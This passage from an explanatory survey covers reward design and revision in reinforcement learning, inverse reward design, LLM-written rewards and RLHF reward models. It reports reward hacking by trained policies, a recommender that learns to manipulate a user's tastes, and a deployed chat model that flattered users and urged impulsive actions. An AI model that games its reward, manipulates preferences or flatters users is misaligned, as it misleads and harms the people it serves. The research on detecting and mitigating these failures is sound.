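The correlations are low partly because ten runs can't rank thousands of similar rewards precisely, and noise in either ranking pulls the correlation towards zero. The ranking also counts fed steps during training, so a reward that speeds up learning does well even if the final policy is no better. All the results come from one gridworld. Still, a team that switches to a new algorithm may have to redesign its reward even though the task and environment haven't changed. Booth and colleagues suggest writing the reward twice, once as a fixed definition of the problem and once as a setting of the learner that the designer can tune.

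### Why designers revise

That suggestion separates two causes of revision that trial and error tends to mix up. Sometimes the designer sees the trained agent do something she doesn't want and realises that the proxy was wrong because it rewarded that behaviour. At other times the proxy was fine but the learner needed help, so the designer adds hints or rescales the numbers until training works. Knox and colleagues accept revision by trial and error in both cases, with conditions. If the agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of what she should measure, she may change the reward, but only to fit that understanding. If she is only helping the learner, she should keep the hints separate from the true reward. The driving teams' weighted sums mixed hints with the true reward, so nobody could tell afterwards which weights expressed a value and which ones were there to get the car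 to move.

A third cause is a change in the environment. Moving the food to another corner can make a gridworld reward function wrong, even though the designer's goal hasn't changed. The move also makes the agent's knowledge of the dynamics out of date, so it has to explore again. Other changes affect only the reward function's weights. Knox and colleagues mention the price of petrol or electricity, which changes often and should change the weight on fuel each time, but doesn't change how the car or the road behaves.

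Finally, people's wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) accounts for this by extending the Markov decision process to use a family of reward functions, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where $\theta$ is the state of the person judging, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can be worth more under one $\theta$ than under another, and the agent's actions may affect which $\theta$ comes next.

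Updating the reward promptly is a sensible response to the other causes of revision, but it can be part of the problem when the agent influences people's preferences. Suppose a reader rates an evening with a book at 2 and an evening of short videos at 1. After two evenings of videos her tastes shift, and from then on she rates videos at 3 and books at 0. Over ten evenings, a recommender that always suggests books collects 20 points. One that always suggests videos collects 1 + 1 + 8 × 3 = 26, although by her original ratings those evenings are worth only 10. If training maximises the ratings as they come in, the recommender will learn to change her tastes. Scoring everything by the original ratings would prevent this, but it would also ignore any change of mind she reached on her own. The 2024 paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such settings and finds that each one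 either may fail to avoid undesirable influence or makes the agent impractically averse to risk.

### Revisions in deployed language models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

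A revision of the reward had helped to cause the trouble. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It is easy to see how this can happen even if nobody touches the primary signal. Suppose that signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone, but loses by 1.3 to 1.5 when training adds the two together. (These numbers are invented.)

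The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company had no test for excessive friendliness and went ahead because the test results were good. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's admission that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. The episode therefore involved both a faulty proxy and a changed environment.

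Outsiders cannot easily tell how often such rewards change. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The number of updates is only a rough guide, because an update can change the example answers in the training data as well as the reward signals.

A company's description of what it wants from its models also changes. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also changed some default behaviours, added guidance on how a model should use context such as earlier conversations, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI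 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

The Model Spec describes the intended behaviour in words and assigns no number to any answer, so it is not itself a reward function. Before it can affect a model, someone has to turn it into training examples, instructions for graders or reward signals, and that takes time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, notes that by OpenAI's account its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, and that the company was still exploring training methods to make them do so.

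### Language models that write the reward

If revising a reward mostly means editing a short program and waiting for a training run, a language model could do the editing. Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built in 2023, works in this way:

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment. It writes a batch of reward functions as Python programs.
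2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each program.
3. The system scores the trained policies with the fitness function $F$, for example the share of attempts in which a robot completes the task, and keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward again, with a summary of how each of its terms developed during training, and writes the next batch.

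The original version of Eureka runs for five rounds of 16 rewards each. It has to train policies because checking a reward's code doesn't show how well the reward works. In a run that the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers recorded, the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and all eight passed the code checks. After a million steps of training, the policy from the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts and the policy from the worst in none.

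Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those human experts wrote for the same benchmarks. Eureka's rewards worked as well or better on every task in Isaac, a set of simulated robots, and on 15 of 20 tasks with dexterous robot hands. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so Eureka was finding different solutions, not just better weights for familiar terms.

Later systems changed the search or the judge. Eureka keeps only the best reward of each round and forgets the rest. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a history of edits. To decide which reward to edit next, their system starts at the root and moves at each fork to the child $c$ of the current node $p$ with the highest value of

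$$\frac{Q(c)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(N(p)+1\big)}{N(c)}}+\sigma\big(v(c)\big)\right).$$

$Q(c)$ reflects the task scores found at $c$ and further down that branch. $N$ counts visits, so the square root gives more weight to branches visited less often. The term $\sigma(v(c))$ is the language model's rescaled rating of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy, and it helps early on, when every policy still scores near zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search proceeds. On seven Isaac tasks, with 80 rewards per task and a small language model, Gao and colleagues report an average score of 1.70 for their system and 0.63 for Eureka, on a scale where a sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written one scores 1. They allowed 512 rewards per task on ten harder tasks with two robot hands.

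In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) store the terms of the reward separately, and in each round the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms. An automated designer, like a human one, can make a good reward worse by revising it, so if no new version comes close to the best score so far, the system returns to the previous set of terms. The researchers added this safeguard because, in their tests, the performance of earlier systems swung severely from one round to the next.

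All of these systems need a score $F$ to compare policies, but nobody has a satisfactory one for tasks such as driving. *REvolve* (2024) therefore uses human judgments. People watch paired videos of trained policies and pick the better policy in each pair, and the system converts their choices into ratings like those used in chess. It keeps several separate populations of reward functions and uses a language model to create new ones from those rated highly, adding the viewers' written comments to the model's instructions.

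*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that judges trained policies using a model that can interpret images. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package to the target, which counted as success. With RDA's first rewards, the robot also succeeded in the wrong way, by leaning on the package with its torso. The image model detected that the hands barely touched the package, and RDA rewrote the reward so that the robot earned points for forward motion only while both hands were touching the package.

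On this task the policy reached full success early, but at that point its behaviour scored only 0.30 for matching the instruction. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka averaged 0.47, though Eureka completed slightly more tasks. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave these ratings, so they are stronger evidence that two models agree than that people would be satisfied.

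### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers reports that its own method wins, but they use different language models, budgets and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one common program so that researchers can compare them fairly. The paper tests six of them, including Eureka, REvolve, RDA and RF-Agent, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm on any given task.

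The automated version of REvolve, which uses the benchmark's score in place of human viewers, did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. Among the other methods, none consistently beat any other by more than the statistical uncertainty. RF-Agent no longer had its large lead over Eureka, though it may have been at a disadvantage because it had only 40 rewards to build its tree from.

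The researchers also took three of the methods apart. They tested 30 design choices on nine tasks by switching each one on and measuring the change in score. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking rewards by whether the task succeeded;
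- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation.

Most of the others had small or uncertain effects, including several that the researchers had invented. When they added a few simple choices to RDA, the resulting method beat all six published methods if it had access to the benchmark's score, and all but REvolve if it didn't.

Searching for a reward function takes a lot of computation. In the paper's example, a search tries five rounds of ten rewards and trains for a million steps on each, for a total of 50 million steps. Most of the actual searches trained 40 policies for a million steps each. On the humanoid tasks, 93 searches took about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly 24 hours to find one reward for one task.

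Several rounds of feedback do not always help. In a separate test with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers compared different ways of generating 16 rewards. On seven tasks, it made little difference whether the language model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over many rounds. On the three harder tasks, writing them all at once did worst.

### High scores and strange walks

The scores in these comparisons come from hand-written measures, which can be wrong too. To check whether better scores meant better behaviour, two of BIRD's authors watched 257 short videos of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's score.

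| Group of tasks | Videos | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot helps a patient) | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.26 |

The two low figures have different explanations. In Assistax, the raters were too generous. A robot arm that reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose looks successful, and the video often doesn't show whether the tool is touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the problem was more with the score. Nine of the 67 walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the benchmark's own reward function), but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and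 these earned comparable rewards. Maximising that reward can therefore produce odd behaviour even without a language model.

In a simulator, a policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause a real patient severe pain.

The two raters helped write the paper and knew the purpose of the study, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people want. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). But 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids were the lowest possible, so that verdict was hardly a matter of taste. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 videos that the raters considered more or less complete looked very unnatural.

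### What automation leaves to people

Automation leads to more revisions because each one takes the designer less effort. An expert in the gridworld study tried about four rewards in an hour, while a typical search in BIRD trains policies on 40. Most of these revisions seem to help the learner. The researchers measured how far the best reward of each round was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the revised rewards taught the learner better, but their average distance from the benchmark's reward rose slightly over five rounds for every method tested. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

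This work usefully addresses the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. A designer who switches to a new algorithm, or moves the food to another corner, can start a new search and let it run. But a search will raise a wrong score as readily as a right one, so someone still has to notice when the score is wrong. Giving that job to a model has its own weakness. For poor and middling policies in the BIRD study, the image model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark's score as the human ratings were. For the best policies, the model's average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 for the human raters. These differences are uncertain, but if they hold, the model is least reliable just when the search has begun to succeed. The researchers also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera angles hid the outcome of a task. The model had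 scored the badly filmed videos anyway, and a person had to look at them to find the problem.

If people change their minds about what they want, the score or the instruction has to change, and the search starts again with about 40 more training runs. Some methods avoid some of this training by starting each policy from the best one so far. LaRes, which BIRD includes but does not test in its comparison, reuses past experience by keeping the recorded steps of all its agents in one shared store and recalculating their rewards for every new candidate reward function.

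## What can be inferred from a reward function that may be wrong?

A designer who revises a reward function usually discards the old one, and the agent then takes the new one just as literally. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence and infers from it the objective the designer probably had. This reverses the problem posed by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who had asked which reward to write for a given objective. A written reward that works in the environment its designer had in mind shows which behaviour she considers good there, but little about situations she never thought of.

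People interpret speech similarly. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design likewise compares the proxy with the other rewards the designer could have written.

### The inference step by step

The method assumes that the reward for a trajectory (one run of states and actions) is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a quantity measured over the trajectory, such as the number of steps on grass. If $\phi(\xi)$ is the vector of feature totals for trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ is the vector of weights, the reward is $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. The proxy has weights $\tilde w$, the intended objective has unknown weights $w^{*}$, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment, which the designer had in mind.

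1. Find the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and call its average feature totals $\tilde\phi$.
2. Score that behaviour under each candidate $w$ for the intended objective. The score is $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$.
3. Assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy the better its behaviour is by her intended objective:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

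4. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each candidate, starting from a prior $P(w)$:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\phi_{v}\big)\,dv .$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. If it is zero, she writes rewards at random, and if it is high, she nearly always finds the best one. The normalising term $Z(w)$ sums over every proxy $v$ she could have written, where $\phi_v$ is the vector of feature totals that $v$ would have produced.

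A small example shows what $Z$ contributes. Suppose the training map has two routes to a target, a four-step route that crosses two cells of grass and a six-step route over dirt. Each step scores −1. The designer gives grass an extra weight of −3, so the robot takes the dirt route. The candidates for the intended grass weight are 0, −3 and −6, all equally probable at first. The dirt route scores −6 under each of them, so the numerator is the same for all three. But the grass route would have scored −4, −10 or −16, so $Z$ differs. If half of the possible proxies lead to each route and $\beta$ is 1, the three probabilities become 5.7%, 46.7% and 47.6%. The robot can conclude that grass is bad but not how bad. It has no reason to prefer the designer's −3 to −6, since a proxy weight of −6 would have produced the same trip.

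In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] works only when food and water are close together. It would not rule out [0, 0, 1, 1] as the intended reward, because both send the agent back and forth between food and water in that layout.

$Z$ is hard to compute because working out what the robot would do under each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and adds up their terms. The other replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour. In effect, the robot works out what the proxy would have it do in training, then infers the reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

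### Planning around lava

Suppose the robot has a feature for lava, but the training map contains no lava. Every trajectory there has a lava total of zero, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $Z$. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +1 each had a probability of one third beforehand, they still do afterwards, as long as the prior doesn't tie the lava weight to the other weights. This holds even if the designer's code explicitly sets the lava weight to 0.

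On a new map, the straight route to the target takes six steps, one of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes ten.

| | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava weight −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Lava weight 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Lava weight +1 | −5 | −10 |
| Average | −9 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a reward of 0 and drives straight through it. A robot that plans using the average over the reward functions it considers possible does the same. If the worst value the prior allowed for lava were −20 instead of −10, this second robot would take the detour, so its safety depends on how bad the prior allows lava to be. Planning this way is always equivalent to planning with the average weights, which discards everything the robot has inferred about its own uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

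*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a computed example of the same effect. A learner knows the reward of every tile on a small map except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it plans with the mean reward, it values the route across the unknown tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so the learner goes around.

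Worst-case planning can still fail, because rewards mean something only in comparison with each other and the worst case depends on the point of comparison. Suppose the robot measures both routes in the table against the straight one. The straight route then scores 0 whatever lava is worth, and the detour scores +6, −4 or −5. The detour's worst case is lower, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results by measuring against the average feature totals from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that seen in training. They expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

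### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the method on grid maps they named Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the side-effect version, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, as in the example above. In another version, two sensors each classified the terrain and always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target, so a literal robot might head for lava. The robot can't infer from the training behaviour which sensor the designer meant to rely on, because shifting weight between the sensors doesn't change that behaviour. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore favours a target on which both sensors agree. In both versions, the robots that used inverse reward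 design touched lava less often than the literal robot.

The harder version had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot received 50 noisy numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer could convey it to the robot in two ways. If she fitted a linear formula to the raw numbers from 1,000 example cells, the results were similar to those of the easy versions. If she trained a classifier on the three terrains she knew and attached rewards to its output, every method did worse. The classifier had to label lava as one of those three terrains, and on a map with several lava cells there was a fair chance that it would label at least one "target". The inference also got worse, because it had to find linear weights that matched behaviour produced by a non-linear classifier.

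Taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it over a whole trajectory. The robot has only a limited sample of candidate weights, and a whole-trajectory worst case protects it only if a single candidate in that sample assigns low reward to every kind of terrain.

The researchers drew the proxies at random in the easy versions and chose one themselves in the harder version. Because no outside designers took part, the experiments test the inference but not its assumption that people's mistakes are random and independent. In the gridworld study, most of the experts made the same mistake of rating single moments, even though the agent adds those ratings up. A model of independent random mistakes can't represent a shared bias like this.

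Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a giant pot of gold. The inference can't find the intended objective unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of it, and a weighted sum of features may not be able to express one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three would match what the designer wants. The inference is also slow in large environments because it involves solving a planning problem. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the remaining uncertainty.

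### Letting the designer choose between rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out one way to ask the designer. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy her cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first scores flights by price alone, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks a $7 non-stop flight, and she considers the job done. The program has never wrongly chosen an overnight flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them. Inverse reward design doesn't help much here, because it learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight was the best one on offer.

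The program can fix this by asking Alice to compare options that are *not* the best. It offers her two rewards, both of which ignore stops. Under the first it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and under the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, which shows that she minds flying overnight. With ten candidate rewards, picking the best one has ten possible results, while enough choices between pairs can reveal any of about 3.6 million complete rankings. Small sets also take less computation, since $Z$ then covers only the rewards on offer.

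To choose a question, the program estimates how much the answer $a$ would reveal:

$$\text{information}=\mathcal H[a]-\mathbb E_{w^{*}}\big[\mathcal H[a\mid w^{*}]\big].$$

$\mathcal H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second subtracts the unpredictability that comes from the designer's inconsistency, which the program can't learn from.

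Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-shopping task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. They measured regret, the reward lost in new environments compared with the best possible policy. Even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, though larger sets did better on the first question. Carefully chosen questions reduced regret further. The program could also learn a non-linear objective while asking only about simple linear rewards. When it wrongly assumed that the objective was linear, its uncertainty fell, but it still performed badly in new environments. Low uncertainty can therefore be misleading in any method of this kind, because the true objective may never have been among the candidates.

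### One environment at a time

Much of the frustration in reward design comes from fixing the behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward $\tilde w_i$ for each of $N$ environments $\tilde M_i$. The rewards may contradict each other, because each counts only as evidence about a common objective. If reward $i$ produces feature totals $\tilde\phi_i$ in its own environment, and $Z_i$ is the normalising term there, the probability of a candidate $w$ is proportional to

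$$P(w)\times\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi_1}}{Z_1(w)}\times\cdots\times\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi_N}}{Z_N(w)} .$$

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online, 30 on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of this gain could have come from the inference and not from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. That helped, but separate rewards still did better.

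In further tests, the advantage of separate rewards depended on how well the problem could be divided. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were trivial with either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Separate rewards saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the path they had to reproduce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted, and the studies did not test that part of the work. The robot then planned with the average of the posterior, so this method makes rewards easier to write but does not make the robot more cautious about lava.

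### Showing designers where their reward fails

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the program choose which environments the designer looks at. After each revision, it searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where the designer's next reward would be most informative, using the same measure of information as above. The designer sees how the agent behaves there and corrects the reward.

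The test used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. Simulated designers who received the program's suggestions ended up with lower regret than those who received random scenes or the most crowded ones. So the hard cases were not always the busy ones. In one suggested scene, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A smaller study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution had a similar result. The rewards that the experts designed with the program's suggestions led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which a test for collisions would not detect.

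The search takes a lot of computation. If the program keeps 1,000 candidate rewards and considers 100 scenes, it may have to solve up to 100,000 planning problems each round. He and Dragan left open how to combine the search efficiently with reinforcement learning, where each planning problem could require a training run.

### Features the designer forgot

Asking about rewards doesn't solve the original lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Rewards that differ only in that weight would produce the same behaviour there, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them. Suggesting new environments helps if one contains lava, but someone must first have included lava in the simulator. He and Dragan warn that the robot may fail in unanticipated ways if its working environment differs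 drastically from those in the collection.

A designer who sees such a failure may realise that her reward lacks a feature. She can add it without starting again. The program measures the new feature in all the behaviour her earlier rewards produced, then repeats the inference with one more weight. If that behaviour varied in the new feature, her old rewards are evidence about it, even though she wasn't thinking of it when she wrote them.

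*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that tries to detect the gap before it causes a failure. The robot learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. If a person cares about a feature and shows it consistently, her demonstrations will hardly vary in it. For example, if she always carries a cup upright but only sometimes passes it over a laptop, the robot has learned about tilt but very little about laptops. It then explains in words which feature it is unsure of and asks for a demonstration that covers it. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking for demonstrations at random.

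*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to correct the robot's beliefs and then to choose which comparisons to ask a person about. It assumes that a list of candidate features already exists, whether people wrote it, the robot learned it or a language model proposed it. A language model could plausibly include lava when an engineer forgets it, but the method cannot consider a feature missing from the list.

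### When the proxy fails where it was written

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward function produces the intended behavior in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that this assumption is often wrong. In the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, for example, a proxy that rewards average speed already leaves cars stuck on the slip road during training. Inverse reward design would treat the stuck cars as evidence of what the designer wants.

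One method keeps the written reward $\tilde r$ and adds a learned correction $g$, so that the agent trains on $\tilde r+g$. In each round, people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and the program fits $g$ to their answers. The fitting is designed to leave $g$ at zero where the written reward already matches people's preferences. Where it doesn't, the fitting favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, since reward hacking usually exploits something that scores too high.

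On four tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. After two corrections, it was clearly ahead on every task except traffic. The answers came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so real people may need more comparisons. On the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

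A deeper objection is that there may be no intended reward to recover. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mistakes each switch for the other, so any reward she would accept as correct makes the agent press the wrong one. This holds only if the reward is for pressing a switch, because a reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. Still, the example shows that a designer's reward reflects both what she wants and what she believes about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore infer which states she expects the agent to reach or avoid, and ask her about those.

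### Caution without a posterior

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning and drop the inference about the designer. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $\rho$ with the proxy on the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then maximises its total under the worst reward that fits this description. With the proxy $\tilde R$ rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, that comes to maximising

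$$\rho\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\mu_{\pi}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb E_{\pi}[\tilde R]^{2}} ,$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visit probabilities depart from those of the reference policy. If $\rho$ is 1, the agent simply follows the proxy. As $\rho$ falls, it has to stay closer to what the reference policy does. Where that policy never goes, the correlation says nothing and the worst reward is unboundedly bad, so unvisited places play the role of lava.

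Across five test environments, the resulting policies had higher worst-case total reward than those from an earlier method, which penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. The new policies were trained to maximise that worst case, however, and on the true reward they were only competitive. Nobody knows $\rho$ in practice, and the values Liu and colleagues chose ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features is less prone to excessive caution, but it performed worse when the true reward used features absent from training.

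The same choices arise with language models. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy for what the user wants, and an agent can exploit the requirements the prompt leaves unstated. During training, the uncertainty is usually about a reward learned from human judgements, and averaging over it helps no more than it did for the robot. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that replacing each answer's estimated advantage over the alternatives with its average over a posterior gives back the ordinary training update. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that one Bayesian way of averaging even rewards uncertainty, because it averages the exponential of the reward. In an invented example where the reward isn't rescaled first, an answer that is certainly worth 1 counts as 1, while an answer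 equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 counts as $\log\frac{1+e^{2}}{2}\approx 1.43$. Training would then push the model towards the answers whose quality is least certain.

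## How can a reward be learned from human judgements?

People who can't write down a reward for what they want can often tell which of two attempts comes closer to it. Reward modelling uses such judgements to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would judge behaviour, and the agent trains with those predictions as its reward. Unlike inverse reward design, this method doesn't need a written reward to start from.

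Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that most later work follows. It is a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment and trains on the rewards that the current model predicts.
2. The program cuts short clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. She picks the better clip, calls them equal, or passes if she can't compare them.
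3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. The agent continues training on the updated model. Its behaviour changes, and this supplies new clips to compare.

### From comparisons to numbers

The reward model has to turn "this clip is better" into a number for each step. It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $\sigma$, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

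$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}} .$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each comparison is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Fitting the model means minimizing the sum of these losses. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

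Suppose the reward model for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld has the faulty reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. In clip A, the agent takes one last bite, becomes thirsty as it eats, and then walks four steps towards the water, hungry and thirsty. In clip B, it stands at the water for five steps, hungry but not thirsty. The predicted totals are 0.5 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 for A and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for B, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{2.2})$, or about 0.10. But the person picks A because she cares about meals, so the loss is $-\log 0.10\approx 2.3$. If she had picked B, it would have been 0.11.

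Training changes each of the four numbers in proportion to the prediction error (0.90) and to how much more often its situation occurs in one clip than in the other. With a step size of 0.1, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which removes most of the incentive to stand at the water. The reward for being fed but thirsty rises from 0.5 to 0.59. The reward for being both hungry and thirsty rises from −0.05 to 0.31, because the person didn't say which part of clip A they liked. The model now gives A a probability of 0.83, but undoing the accidental reward for thirst will take more comparisons.

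### The first experiments

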